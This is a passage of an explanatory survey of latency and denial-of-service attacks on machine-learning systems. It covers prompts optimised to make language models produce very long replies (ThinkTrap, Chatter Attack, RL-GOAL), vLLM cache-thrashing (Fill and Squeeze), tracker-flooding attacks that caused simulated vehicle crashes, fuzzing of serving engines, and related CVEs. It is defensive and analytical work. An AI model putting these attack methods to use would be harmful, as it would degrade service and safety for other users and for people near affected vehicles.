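*ThinkTrap* tested its attack on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, and capped each reply at 4,096 tokens. On four of them, the attack reached that cap after using no more than 10,000 tokens on the search, which cost about 2 cents for DeepSeek R1 and 10 cents for Gemini. The other four needed up to 100,000 tokens. The attack outperformed four older methods in almost every case, but the genetic search from *Sponge Examples* did better on the small Llama 3.2 when the budget was very low.

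A reply of 4,096 tokens is long but not extraordinary. In tests by Miao and colleagues, the reasoning model QwQ-32b averaged 3,956 tokens on unaltered questions from a mathematics benchmark. ThinkTrap's results on commercial services therefore show that an ordinary user can cheaply find prompts that produce long replies, but not that the replies would go on indefinitely. ThinkTrap's prompts for one DeepSeek model mostly drew fewer than 800 tokens from unrelated models, though they often worked on models trained on the same set of example answers.

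Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, built a benchmark for comparing such attacks. Their measure, the over-generation factor, is the length of the output divided by the model's context window. They tested two attackers:

- EOGen is an evolutionary search over prompts of three to seven English words. It rewards long outputs and penalises long prompts and early end markers.
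- RL-GOAL is a small neural network that learns by trial and error to write an opening of up to 64 tokens for a chosen output length. The team trained it against the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

On Microsoft's Phi-3, which has a 4,096-token window, EOGen produced outputs averaging 1.39 times the length of the window, compared with 0.27 times for ordinary instructions. RL-GOAL's outputs averaged 2.70 times the window, or about 11,000 tokens, and 46% of them ran until they hit the cap. The average running time rose from 49 to 220 seconds.

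Other models were harder to attack. Against a DeepSeek coding model, EOGen's average factor of 0.49 was no better than the 0.50 from a few random words. RL-GOAL raised the factor for a 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 only from 0.09 to 0.50, and none of that model's outputs reached the cap. The attackers did not need the models' weights, but they had more control than a typical customer. They knew how each model splits text into tokens, ran open models themselves and let outputs continue for up to four context windows. An operator who stopped every output at one window would keep the factor at or below 1. Manu and colleagues did not test models with more than 13 billion parameters.

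Miao and colleagues' Chatter Attack is aimed at reasoning models. Earlier methods tried to make a model repeat a long fixed text, or to suppress the end marker at every step. Both are hard to optimise because a model picks each token partly at random, and one unexpected token can take the output in a different direction. The Chatter Attack aims for a short phrase expressing doubt at the start of the reasoning, after which the model tends to keep re-checking its work. It places 20 tokens before an ordinary question and chooses them to minimise a weighted sum of three terms:

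1. The first is small when the model is likely to begin with the chosen phrase.
2. The second is small when later steps, especially after words such as "wait" and "however", give a lot of attention to that phrase.
3. The third is small when the model's choice of next token is very uncertain, which makes it less likely to settle on an answer.

The main version of the attack uses gradients, so it needs the model's weights. On school-level arithmetic problems, it raised the average output of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 424 to 13,346 tokens, under a limit of 16,384, and the average time from 4.7 to 105 seconds. With the first term alone, the output still averaged 8,088 tokens, so the opening phrase accounts for much of the effect. On the same problems, output grew by a factor of only 3.3 for QwQ-32b and 7.8 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b.

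The attack also reduced the DeepSeek model's accuracy on a harder mathematics benchmark from 92.5% to 16.4%, mainly because many outputs reached the limit before giving a final answer. An ordinary accuracy check would reveal this drop, but would not reveal an attack that only increased latency.

A second version replaces the gradients with a statistical model that predicts which openings to try next. Miao and colleagues call it black-box, but its score depends on the probability the target model gave to particular tokens. A user can compute the score only if the service returns these probabilities, as some do. This version raised the output of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, from 240 to 2,860 tokens on the arithmetic problems and by factors of 2.6 to 3.2 on three harder benchmarks.

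An ordinary user can also prepare the opening on an open model and send it to a commercial one. On the arithmetic problems, this roughly doubled the output of OpenAI's o3 and lengthened DeepSeek-R1's by 24%. The increases were much larger on the open models for which the team had optimised the openings. They were 7.8-fold on gpt-oss-20b, the source of the text sent to o3, and 31-fold on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the source of the text sent to DeepSeek-R1.

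### Hardware, output limits and other users

Attacks on sparsity work only on hardware that takes advantage of it. Gu and colleagues point out that the usual GPU code generally doesn't skip individual zeros, so an image takes about the same amount of computation however many neurons it activates. The risk is greater for specialised low-power chips. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* studies spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, and estimates the extra energy used on Loihi-1, a chip designed for them. Attacks that lengthen a language model's output work on any hardware, because every extra token needs another pass through the model.

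A limit on output length reduces the damage, but how much depends on the server's capacity. Li and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on four consumer graphics cards and sent it ten ThinkTrap prompts a minute. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, the delay grew by about four minutes per prompt at first, and after about 80 prompts the cards ran out of memory and requests began to fail. A limit of 1,024 tokens hardly helped. The service still slowed down at 256 tokens and stayed stable only at 128.

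If every reply reached the limit, ten replies a minute would require 43 tokens per second at a limit of 256 tokens and 21 at a limit of 128. The server's capacity was therefore probably between those two rates, and ten ordinary users each requesting a paragraph every minute might also have overloaded it. The server also ran on Transformers, a general-purpose library, rather than a serving engine with continuous batching.

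Miao and colleagues used the vLLM inference engine on one data-centre GPU to simulate a service that received a request every two to four seconds. A tenth of the requests came from the second version of the Chatter Attack. The average number of requests in progress rose from 2.2 to 17.4, and a limit of 8,192 output tokens brought it down to 6.2. Generation slowed from 79 to 60 tokens per second. The time to first token rose from 22 to 40 milliseconds, an increase that a user would not notice.

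Gu and colleagues found that both primary studies and earlier surveys of latency attacks usually measure only the extra work done by the model, not the effect on other users. The Chatter Attack made the attacker's output up to 18 times as long, which delayed the start of other users' answers by 18 milliseconds.

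## When a slow model becomes a failed system

An attack can slow one component hundreds of times over without making the whole system late, if that component normally takes little time and the deadline leaves room. Gu and colleagues name six system properties that determine whether a slowdown matters: the slowed component's share of the total time, the slack before the deadline, any existing caps, whether extra work builds up over time, who shares the resources, and the fallback when an answer is late.

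### From a slower stage to a missed deadline

Suppose a pipeline normally takes time *T*, and one stage accounts for a fraction *f* of it. An attack slows that stage by a factor *A*. If the stages run one after another and nothing else changes, the attacked stage now takes *AfT* and the others still take (1 − *f*)*T*. The whole pipeline slows by a factor of

1 + f(A − 1)

It misses a deadline *D* only if

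A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

Suppose the delivery robot takes 40 milliseconds to process an image and has a deadline of 100 milliseconds. Two of the 40 milliseconds go to a tracker, a program that follows each object from one image to the next, so *f* is 0.05. The threshold is then 1 + 1.5/0.05 = 31. A tracker running 31 times slower takes 62 milliseconds and everything else still takes 38, which adds up to the 100-millisecond deadline. If the tracker normally took half of the 40 milliseconds, the robot would miss its deadline once the tracker ran more than four times slower.

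The formula does not apply to systems that overlap their stages, with the detector starting on the next image while the tracker finishes the last one. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *TrackFlood* that a slower tracker does not reduce such a system's throughput until the tracker takes longer than the detector. Beyond that point, the tracker alone determines throughput.

Slowing one stage of a model has a limited effect on total latency if that stage normally takes a small share of the time. Gu and colleagues describe an example in their survey, an attack called Groundswell. It increased the number of candidate boxes in one detector 188-fold, from 101 to about 19,000, but total latency rose only 2.7-fold, from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. This still exceeded the 30-millisecond budget that its developers had chosen. The detector also kept only 18% of its original detections,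 so the attack damaged its accuracy at least as much as its speed. A stealthier version kept 64% of the detections and stayed within the budget, at 24 milliseconds.

### False objects that build up in a tracker

For each new image, a typical tracker predicts where every known object should be and compares each prediction with each new box. With *m* tracked objects and *n* boxes, that takes about *m* × *n* comparisons. A box that matches no prediction can start a new track. The tracker keeps an unmatched track for a set number of images, *R*, because the object may only be hidden.

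*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) exploits this memory. Detection software usually caps the number of boxes per image at *N*, which limits the work an attacker can create with a single image. SlowTrack alters the images so that false objects appear in one region and then another, where they match no existing track and start new ones. It returns to each region before the tracker deletes the old tracks, so the pool can grow towards *R* × *N* tracks. With *R* = 30 and *N* = 300, both defaults in the widely used Ultralytics software, that would be 9,000 tracks and 2.7 million comparisons per image.

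The team tested four combinations of detector and tracker on three GPUs, using the detectors' weights to design the attack. On average, tracking time rose by 453.8 times its normal value, and total time rose by 28.4 times its normal value. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that tracking normally took about 6% of the total, though the same calculation for individual set-ups gives shares from about 2% to 44%.

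A larger slowdown factor did not always mean a longer delay. In one test, tracking time increased by 341 times its normal value with the FairMOT tracker and by 52 times with BoT-SORT. The BoT-SORT pipeline was still slower under attack, taking 3.8 seconds per image compared with 1.8 for FairMOT, because it had been slower to begin with.

Gu and colleagues also report measurements of SlowTrack on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and vehicles. The average pool grew from 20.5 to 1,678 tracks, and tracking time rose from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds. This 43-fold slowdown was far below SlowTrack's published average, but it made the system miss every 50-millisecond deadline. A standard tracking accuracy score fell from 57 to 1, so an operator who monitored accuracy would have noticed the attack.

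### How much slack the system has

Newer detectors such as YOLOv10 produce one box per object without a separate filter, so their running time barely depends on the image. *TrackFlood* tested whether an attacker could still overload the tracker that processes their output by adding a fixed pattern, computed for each detector, to driving images not used to design it. On a Jetson AGX Orin, the detectors' running time stayed within 1% of normal.

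The pattern could change each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most 4, 8, 16 or 32. Researchers commonly use 8 as the limit for changes that people would hardly notice. The table gives the slowdown of the whole pipeline with YOLOv10 and the share of images that missed a 33-millisecond deadline, which corresponds to 30 images per second.

| Largest change | ByteTrack | OC-SORT | BoT-SORT |
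|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.02×, 0% late | 1.00×, 0% late | 1.01×, 7% late |
| 8 | 1.47×, 0% late | 2.11×, 0% late | 1.14×, 12% late |
| 16 | 2.59×, 0% late | 4.37×, 17% late | 1.51×, 70% late |
| 32 | 6.90×, 62% late | 13.54×, 100% late | 3.30×, 100% late |

BoT-SORT missed the most deadlines even though it had the smallest relative slowdown. It takes roughly 12 to 21 milliseconds per image to correct for camera movement, however many boxes there are. This fixed time makes the relative slowdown look small, but it also uses up most of the spare time before each deadline. With the other trackers and any of the three detectors, no image missed its deadline at a change of 8.

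### Caps that turn delay into lost data

A cap can stop a delay from growing, but the system may then discard work it needed. In *AESOP*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied pipelines in which a detector sends different kinds of object to different models. One traffic-monitoring pipeline sends each person to a face recogniser that needs about 10 billion arithmetic operations, and each car to a licence-plate reader that needs about 332 billion. A false detection of a car therefore creates about 32 times as much work as a false detection of a person.

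AESOP estimates how much computation each route requires and aims its false objects at the route that requires the most. In an expressway surveillance pipeline, this raised total computation 2,407-fold, compared with 117-fold for the best attack on the detector alone. The pipeline used untrained models, so the figure is better evidence of how much computation its routes require relative to each other than of how a working camera would behave.

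A large increase in computation may cause only a modest delay. In a pipeline for missing-child alerts, computation rose 622-fold, but total time rose from 5.0 to 24.7 seconds. A language model at the end took most of the normal running time, and it received a summary of limited length however many false objects the detector reported. In one traffic test, false cars caused more computation than false people but less delay. The GPU handled the large plate-reading jobs for cars efficiently, while the many small face-recognition jobs for people ran largely one after another.

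The team then tested a traffic pipeline with trained models. Ten ordinary images produced 6 requests to the plate reader, while ten attacked images produced 9,315, and throughput fell from 0.578 to 0.006 images per second. Adding two common protections, ignoring detections with less than 50% confidence and processing requests in batches of 16, raised throughput to only 0.018.

Queues that discarded new items when full brought throughput back to between 0.29 and 0.40 images per second, but only by dropping 96% to 97% of requests. *AESOP* argues that a real traffic camera would lose the same proportion of genuine vehicles, since the queue cannot distinguish them from false ones. This is plausible, but the test did not measure it because every image was attacked. In a separate test without these queue limits, one attacked image among 100 halved throughput.

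### When other users share the delay

Some systems, like the delivery robot, answer easy inputs on a local device and send uncertain ones to a larger model in the cloud. GateDrain, another attack in Gu and colleagues' survey, alters images to make the local model less confident. In one test, it raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%, more than doubling cloud demand.

On a busy server, this can delay other users by much more than a factor of two. For a single server with random arrivals and job lengths, a standard queueing formula gives the average response time as

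time for one job / (1 − u)

where *u* is the fraction of time that the server is busy. At 40% busy, an average request takes about 1.7 times as long as the job itself. If demand rises 2.16-fold, the server is busy 86% of the time and the multiple becomes 7.4. GateDrain's developers simulated a cloud service near its capacity and looked at the slowest 1% of other users' requests. The delay at which this slowest group began rose between 2.3-fold and 12.8-fold, depending on the pattern of arrivals.

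### What a vehicle does with a late answer

The harm from a missed deadline depends on the system's fallback. Ma and colleagues tested the SlowTrack attack on Baidu Apollo, a complete self-driving system, in a simulator. In one scenario another car changed lanes, and in the other the vehicle approached a junction with a stop sign. They ran each scenario ten times with each of four trackers, and the vehicle crashed in 76 of the 80 runs (95%). Two earlier attacks that targeted only the detector caused crashes in 20% and 41% of runs, and the vehicle never crashed without an attack.

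In these runs, the team inserted a modelled delay into Apollo rather than having it process altered images. They based the delay on their earlier timing tests, where SlowTrack had slowed one common pipeline to about 1.1 seconds per image. The crashes are therefore evidence of how Apollo, as configured, handles late perception. A vehicle that stopped safely whenever its perception fell behind would lose availability but might avoid the collision.

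*SlowTrack* changed pixels directly, which an attacker at the roadside cannot do. *SlowPerception* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead used a projector to cast patterns onto surfaces near the road, causing an average delay of 2.5 seconds in physical tests. The attacker needs the detector's weights but only a rough idea of how the tracker works.

SlowPerception also accounts for the vehicle's likely reaction, since a car that perceives dozens of objects ahead may brake before it can hit anything. Trackers usually report an object only after detecting it in several consecutive images, so the attack keeps most false objects from being detected often enough to be reported. These objects use computing time without appearing in the output. In simulators, the attack caused failures such as collisions or running a stop sign in 97% of cases on average. SlowTrack and an older attack caused none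 under the same physical constraints, but their delays were also about nine to ten times shorter, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of hiding the false objects.

### Fast box filters and reported crashes

One independent evaluation seems to contradict these results. According to Gu and colleagues, Monteuuis and colleagues timed the box filter on seven hardware platforms using artificial sets of candidates. They concluded that on a GPU, the filter would stay within a budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds for any number of candidates a detector could actually produce. YOLOv5 limits the number to 25,000, and the later YOLOv8 limits it to 8,000. On a CPU, an attacker could push YOLOv5's filter to 2 seconds, but YOLOv8's would stay below half a second.

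The crash studies are compatible with this because nearly all of their delay came from the tracker. In tests that simulated the projection on recorded driving scenes, *SlowPerception* measured an average total delay of 8.26 seconds. The box filter took about 0.02 seconds. The tracker accounted for 99.6% of the delay, and its pool grew from 26 to about 2,700 tracks. Running the box filter on a GPU does not limit the size of that pool.

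Other findings from the evaluation do weaken the case for practical attacks. The four box-filter attacks tested did not work on a different version or size of detector, and the fixed patterns used in two of them failed on a different set of images. SlowPerception's patterns worked on two sets of driving images and three trackers, but they were made with knowledge of the detector's weights. SlowTrack leaves attacks without that knowledge to future work. The evaluation did not include DetStorm, a projector attack with reported delays of up to 8.1 seconds, because its code was not public.

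## How one user's requests can stall or corrupt another's on a shared server

In a 2026 test on vLLM, Wang and colleagues found that very long answers to some users had very little effect on others, although many papers on latency attacks infer that one such answer denies service to everyone else on the server. They ran Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on a GPU with 48 GB of memory and let it process 16 requests at a time. The hostile requests used LoopLLM, an attack that makes a model repeat itself at length. Even when these requests made up 50% to 75% of the load, other users' time to first token rose by only about 3% to 5.7%.

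The Chatter Attack's effect on other users was similarly small. ThinkTrap caused much longer delays, but on a server without continuous batching.

### Why long answers barely delay other users

Under continuous batching, each running request takes one of *B* places in the shared batch, and the scheduler refills a place as soon as its request finishes. A hostile request that goes on for thousands of tokens keeps its own place, but the other *B* − 1 places empty and refill as usual. Wang and colleagues' first proposition is that one hostile request adds, on average, at most

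(prefill time of the hostile request) / B

to another user's TTFT. With 16 places and a prefill of 100 milliseconds, that is 6.25 milliseconds. The length of the hostile answer does not appear in the formula.

The proposition assumes that the server has spare memory and is using less than 1 − 1/*B* of its capacity, or about 94% with 16 places. Sixteen hostile requests that never ended would take every place, and nobody else's request could start.

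Other users' text did arrive slightly more slowly in the test, by about 5 milliseconds per token, or 7%. At each decoding step the GPU reads the cached keys and values of every running request, so a step takes roughly

a × F / (memory bandwidth) + b

where *F* is the total number of cached tokens, *a* is the number of bytes stored per token, and *b* is the time for work that does not depend on the cache. In the earlier example of OPT on a 40 GB GPU, each step reads 26 GB of weights, and a full cache adds up to 12 GB. If reading memory took all the time, everyone's tokens would take about 46% longer with a full cache than with an empty one. This is too small a slowdown to deny anyone service, but it affects the attacker's tokens too, and so gives the attacker a way to estimate how full the cache is.

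### What happens when the cache fills up

Wang and colleagues then designed an attack, Fill and Squeeze, that removes the spare memory on which this protection depends. They describe the scheduler as having three states:

- **Idle:** the cache has free blocks and new requests can start promptly, although the GPU may be busy.
- **Saturated:** the request at the head of the queue needs more blocks than are free, and everything behind it waits.
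- **Thrashing:** the engine repeatedly evicts running requests to free memory and then has to restore them.

Suppose the request at the head of the queue has a 640-token prompt and needs 40 blocks of 16 tokens, but only 30 are free. By default vLLM admits requests strictly in order, so the delivery robot's 160-token question has to wait too, even though it needs only 10 blocks and the GPU may have computing time to spare. Engineers call this head-of-line blocking.

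Running requests also need another block for every 16 tokens they generate. When none is free, vLLM evicts the request it admitted most recently and puts it at the front of the waiting queue. Recent versions discard the evicted request's cache and later recompute it from the prompt and the tokens already generated. Older versions could instead copy the cache to the computer's main memory and back over a slower connection.

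The attacker begins with prompts that produce long answers, which fill most of the cache. Shorter, cheaper requests then repeatedly push it over its limit. The attacker pauses while the cache is over the limit, because the engine evicts the newest request first and that might be the attacker's own.

A few of an attacker's tokens can force the engine to reprocess a much longer request from another user. If that user's prompt and partial answer come to 4,000 tokens, one extra block for 16 of the attacker's tokens can trigger an eviction, and the engine then has to process all 4,000 again, which is 250 times as many. The imbalance can be greater for long texts because the attention part of the recomputation grows with the square of the length. Wang and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, since engines can reuse saved prefixes and have faster attention code. The attacker also can't buy exactly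 16 tokens at the right moment. The shorter requests drew answers of about 500 tokens, which cost about $0.00075 each at the assumed price of $1.50 per million output tokens.

### Estimating memory use from outside

The attacker estimates how full the cache is by timing the gaps between tokens in a streamed answer. Cache use accounted for more than 95% of the variation in these gaps with four or more requests running at once, and 65% with only one. However, the cache was never more than about 9% full in those tests, and the relationship becomes less regular near the limit, where evictions add further delays.

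Wang and colleagues therefore used a classifier that estimates cache use from a series of gaps. The attacker trains it on a rented copy of the same model and type of GPU, where the actual cache use is visible. On Qwen3-8B, the classifier picked the correct level of cache use, out of ten, 87% of the time. The attacker needs to know which model and hardware the victim's server uses, but doesn't need access to the server.

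The team also worked with an industry partner to observe, without attacking, a production service running a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Accuracy was 77% with one copy of the model and 68% when a gateway alternated requests between two copies. The timing signal therefore persists over a real network and with some load balancing. However, the cache in the two-copy test was never more than 63% full, so the team could not measure how reliably an attacker would recognise a nearly full cache in that setup.

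### How long the victims waited

The main experiments used vLLM 0.11.2 with its default settings and one 48 GB GPU per test. Ordinary users sent short instructions at random intervals. For comparison, the team ran LoopLLM and ExtendAttack at fixed intervals, regardless of the state of the cache. ExtendAttack makes a model work through many trivial decoding tasks. Fill and Squeeze can use any prompts that produce long answers, so the team tested it with both plain-language requests and ExtendAttack's prompts.

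Each cell of the table gives the average time to first token (TTFT) for ordinary users, their average time per output token, and what the attacker paid per run.

| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 s, 35 ms | 0.13 s, 68 ms | 0.08 s, 38 ms |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 s, 114 ms, $0.80 | 3.46 s, 126 ms, $0.71 | 1.07 s, 57 ms, $1.06 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 s, 80 ms, $0.92 | 10.55 s, 164 ms, $0.68 | 13.29 s, 189 ms, $0.85 |
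| Fill and Squeeze, plain prompts | 11.05 s, 194 ms, $0.75 | 97.83 s, 244 ms, $0.67 | 5.31 s, 90 ms, $0.95 |
| Fill and Squeeze, ExtendAttack prompts | 35.95 s, 182 ms, $0.42 | 104.50 s, 159 ms, $0.46 | 16.08 s, 158 ms, $0.86 |

Wang and colleagues give the increase in time to first token (TTFT) as 75- to 742-fold in their abstract and 20- to 280-fold in their introduction. Their detailed results show increases of about 68- to 743-fold with plain prompts, a wider range than the abstract's, which leaves out the DeepSeek model. With ExtendAttack's prompts, the increases were roughly 200- to 800-fold. Time per token rose 2.3- to 5.6-fold across the two kinds of prompt.

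The waits behind these averages were very uneven. On Qwen3-8B with plain prompts, the slowest 1% of requests waited at least 400 seconds for a first token, which accounts for at least 4 of the 11 seconds in the average.

The table also shows that continuous batching protected other users from the delays of long answers only while the cache had room. LoopLLM raised TTFT by no more than 5.7% in the first test but 12-fold in this one on the same model, and vLLM evicted requests 1,104 times. On the DeepSeek model, sending ExtendAttack prompts at fixed intervals did more damage than Fill and Squeeze with plain prompts. Timing the same ExtendAttack prompts to the state of the cache lengthened the wait by only another 21% and cost a cent more. On Qwen3-8B, the same timing made the wait 42 times as long for less than half the price.

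In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, the team removed parts of the attack one at a time. Average TTFT was 12.1 seconds under the full attack and 3.6 seconds with only long-answer prompts. Short-answer prompts alone had no effect because they never filled the cache. Without the pauses, the average fell to 0.8 seconds because the engine often evicted the attacker's own requests.

Servers with more GPUs were harder to attack. Splitting the model across four GPUs instead of two greatly reduced the delay, and with eight GPUs an attack of the same strength failed. It also failed against Llama-3.1-8B, which ran with a limit of 8,192 tokens and tended to end its answers early. But in simulations based on records of real use, the attack cost about 40% less at busy times because other users had already filled much of the cache. Wang and colleagues did not attack any commercial service, and their results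 apply most directly to small models on one or two GPUs with vLLM's default settings.

### A different engine can be easier to block

When SGLang decides whether to admit a request, it counts the memory already in use and reserves room for the request's future output, up to 4,096 tokens. About 24 requests that allow long answers can therefore reserve a 100,000-token pool before the model has generated much of their output. If the next request in the queue needs more than the remaining budget, the scheduler stops admitting requests, even though some of the memory is unused.

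This makes SGLang easier to block with attacks that don't target the cache. On Gemma3-12B, the average time to first token was 267 seconds under LoopLLM, compared with 212 seconds under Fill and Squeeze. Engorgio, an older attack, had no measurable effect on the same model under vLLM, but the average under SGLang was 201 seconds. These results have no attack-free baseline, so ordinary overload may account for part of the delay. On Qwen3-8B, Fill and Squeeze was the strongest attack, with an average of 42 seconds, while Engorgio's average was only 0.09 seconds.

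### Testing a server with overlapping requests

Fill and Squeeze exploits a scheduler that is working as designed. Programming errors can also let one user's requests affect another's, and tests that send one request at a time often miss these errors. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF, a fuzzing tool for finding errors that appear only when requests overlap.

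GRIEF's test input is a timed trace, a list of time-stamped events such as sending, cancelling or disconnecting a request. The tool shifts the times, adds or deletes events, and joins pieces of different traces. For example, it can join a trace that fills the cache to one that then puts the full cache under heavy load. It keeps the traces that cause unusual delays, memory use or output and varies them further. Requests with the same prompt label always contain the same text, so if their answers differ, the prompt is not the cause.

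Servers are noisy, and one slow reply or unexpected word proves little. GRIEF therefore confirms suspected flaws in stages:

1. It flags visible problems such as timeouts, severe delays, corrupted text and memory that the engine failed to release.
2. It replays the trace with random word choice switched off. If the new text differs, GRIEF finds the first token that changed and compares the probabilities that the replay assigned to the old and new tokens. If these were 40% and 41%, a tiny rounding difference could have tipped the choice, and GRIEF dismisses the case. If they were 0.1% and 98%, it keeps the case.
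3. Where the engine provides records of its cache blocks, GRIEF checks them for improper reuse. It reports such a problem only if at least two-thirds of the repeated runs reproduce it.

Zhao and colleagues ran the tool for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, using a very small model to test many traces. They reported 15 potential flaws in May 2026. Developers had confirmed 10, and two had CVE identifiers, the reference numbers for publicly known vulnerabilities. The paper classifies only 13 of them by type: seven that corrupted shared state, four that slowed other requests, and two that crashed or froze the server. By July, according to Brachfeld, the total had risen to 16 flaws and four CVEs, with confirmations still at 10.

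### One client that starved eight others

In the first case Zhao and colleagues examined closely, eight clients sent requests to vLLM running a model with half a billion weights on an H100, a fast data-centre GPU. Normally, half of the requests received a first token within 12.1 milliseconds, and 99% within 26.8. A ninth client then sent one type of valid request over and over, one at a time.

Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds, about 1,550 times longer than normal. No more first tokens arrived after those 16. The server stayed up and reported no error. When the ninth client stopped, the median wait returned to 12.2 milliseconds.

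In a similar run, the team traced when the operating system gave CPU time to the part of vLLM that drives every request. The hostile request greatly increased the work this part had to do on the CPU at each step, and the operating system kept interrupting it, so the GPU sat idle between steps. Continuous batching could not help because the program that schedules the batch was not running for much of the time. Neither a full cache nor a long queue explains the stall, and a fairer queue inside vLLM would not have solved it.

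*CVE-2026-9540*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), probably refers to this flaw. It describes a remote denial of service in vLLM 0.19.0, one of the versions the team used, and lists the fix as awaiting acceptance. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-9540* (2026) and the public record of GRIEF's cache-corruption flaw credit the same reporter.

### A crash built from valid requests

The second case involves LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a shared base model. A server can keep several adapters loaded and apply a different one to each request. In SGLang, the scheduler tracks which adapters are active, while a separate component manages the loaded ones.

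GRIEF found a trace of 53 events that made these two records differ. The trace combined a nearly full cache, prompts of very different lengths, simultaneous requests for the base model and two adapters, and a burst of requests for one adapter. SGLang handled each condition when it occurred alone, but together they produced a batch that broke one of the program's internal rules, and the server shut down.

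The tool found the crash in about two minutes, and replaying the trace crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds. The server failed some time after the requests that caused the crash, so its log showed mostly normal activity just beforehand. An engineer who looked only at the last request would probably blame the wrong one. The full trace preserves the order and timing needed to reproduce the crash.

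*CVE-2026-10300* (2026), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a crash in the same component and version of SGLang. It rates the severity as low and exploitation as difficult, and the fix was still awaiting acceptance in July. The low rating may understate the risk for an operator whose robots all depend on one server.

A similar vLLM flaw affects speculative decoding, in which a fast method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234*, a specially crafted set of requests can produce a token ID outside the model's vocabulary. This crashes the engine and stops service for every client until the engine restarts.

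### Wrong answers that look like the model's own

The third case affects integrity rather than availability. Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B school-level arithmetic problems with known answers. They ran each problem ten times in each of three settings: alone, alongside a normal request, and alongside a request designed to trigger a suspected cache error. Answers that were stable in the first two settings changed in the third.

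In one problem, a woman has 24 baby outfits from a friend, receives twice as many at a party and gets another 15 from her mother. When the problem ran alone, the model correctly added 24, 48 and 15 to get 87 in all ten trials. When the trigger request ran alongside it, the model left out the first 24 and answered 63 in all ten. The explanation was still fluent and the answer was in the usual format.

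Some answers were recorded as errors even though the model had reached the right conclusion. In a problem about chicken feed, the model correctly answered 20, then rechecked its work until the text was cut short. The program that read the answers picked out the last number, 40. The model's reasoning had changed, but its arithmetic was still right.

These changes are hard to explain as prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in an attacker's text. When the team replaced the trigger with a repeated artificial phrase, and then with a long string of digits, each affected request still produced the same corrupted answer, bit for bit. If the model had been following or copying the attacker's words, different words should have produced different answers. The result depended on the victim's prompt and its position in the schedule. An attacker could therefore disturb an answer but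 not choose what it said.

Such a mistake came with no error message, so a user would probably blame the model. If the user asked again after the trigger request had finished, the model would probably give the right answer, and the first reply would look like a random mistake.

### A dispute over the cause

The vulnerability record for this case has been disputed. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), the proposed patch did not fix the problem, and a third party suggested that ordinary batching could explain the different answers. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. vLLM may use different GPU routines for batches of different shapes, which changes the order of addition. If two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, the difference can change which one is chosen, and that can change the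 rest of the answer. The dispute was still open when OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), a copy of the record in another database, was last modified on 28 October.

The answers stayed stable when they were batched with normal requests, but this counts against the explanation only if those requests gave the batch the same shape as the trigger did. The answers were also identical with three different triggers, which is inconclusive because rounding depends on the shape of the batch and not on the words in other users' prompts. Triggers of similar length could all produce the same change.

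vLLM has a setting that makes results independent of how it groups requests. If the wrong answers persisted with that setting on, rounding could not be the cause. The probabilities at the first changed token would also help, since rounding should only reverse near-ties. Even if rounding turns out to be the cause, another customer's request would still have changed the answer from 87 to 63, though without any leak or misuse of cached data.

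The dispute concerns one record, and developers confirmed all seven state-corruption flaws in Zhao and colleagues' breakdown. Brachfeld also reports that one user's private prompt sometimes appeared in another user's session, which rounding could not cause.

A separate flaw in vLLM could give one user part or all of another user's result. NVD's *CVE-2026-73558* describes a calculation in GPU code that could produce a number too large for the space reserved for it, which could make the code read the wrong user's data from the shared batch. Version 0.27.0 fixed the error. On an earlier version, the delivery robot could have asked about a notice on a door and received part of a stranger's answer, while its own answer, with details of a customer's home, went to someone else.

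## Network attacks and lost connections

A serving engine can only handle requests that reach it. The delivery robot's question about a door has to cross a mobile network, the internet and often a protective proxy, and the answer has to come back the same way. Three things can go wrong:

- **Flood:** so much traffic reaches the service that it has no capacity left for the robot's question, even though the robot's own link works.
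- **Cut or slow link:** the question or the answer doesn't arrive in time, even though the service may be idle. A damaged cable, a failed router or a radio jammer can all cause this.
- **Altered message:** the message arrives on time, but someone has changed its content.

Floods and lost links are availability failures, and an altered message is an integrity failure. A flood and a lost link look the same to the robot because no answer arrives before its time limit. It can often tell them apart by contacting a different server. If that server replies, the mobile link is working and the problem is beyond it.

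### Floods against AI services

Some floods fill a network link with packets that are not part of any real session. Others send well-formed web requests, which the server has to read and check. A service that requires an account key can reject most of these requests before they reach a GPU, so an attacker without accounts usually has to overwhelm the front end rather than the model.

The best-documented case at an AI company is OpenAI's outage of November 2023. According to the incident log in OpenAI's *Periodic outages across ChatGPT and API* (2023), engineers began investigating at 12:03 p.m. Pacific time on 8 November and applied a fix 38 minutes later, but the outages continued into the evening. OpenAI then blamed "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack", meaning a flood of traffic from many machines. It declared the incident resolved the next afternoon, about 25 hours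 after the first log entry.

OpenAI did not name an attacker. SecurityWeek's *Major ChatGPT Outage Caused by DDoS Attack* reported that the hacker group Anonymous Sudan had claimed responsibility. The Decoder's *DDoS attack hits ChatGPT and OpenAI's API* (2023) added that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned of instability because use of newly released features was far above expectations. Legitimate demand may therefore have left the service with less spare capacity to handle the attack traffic.

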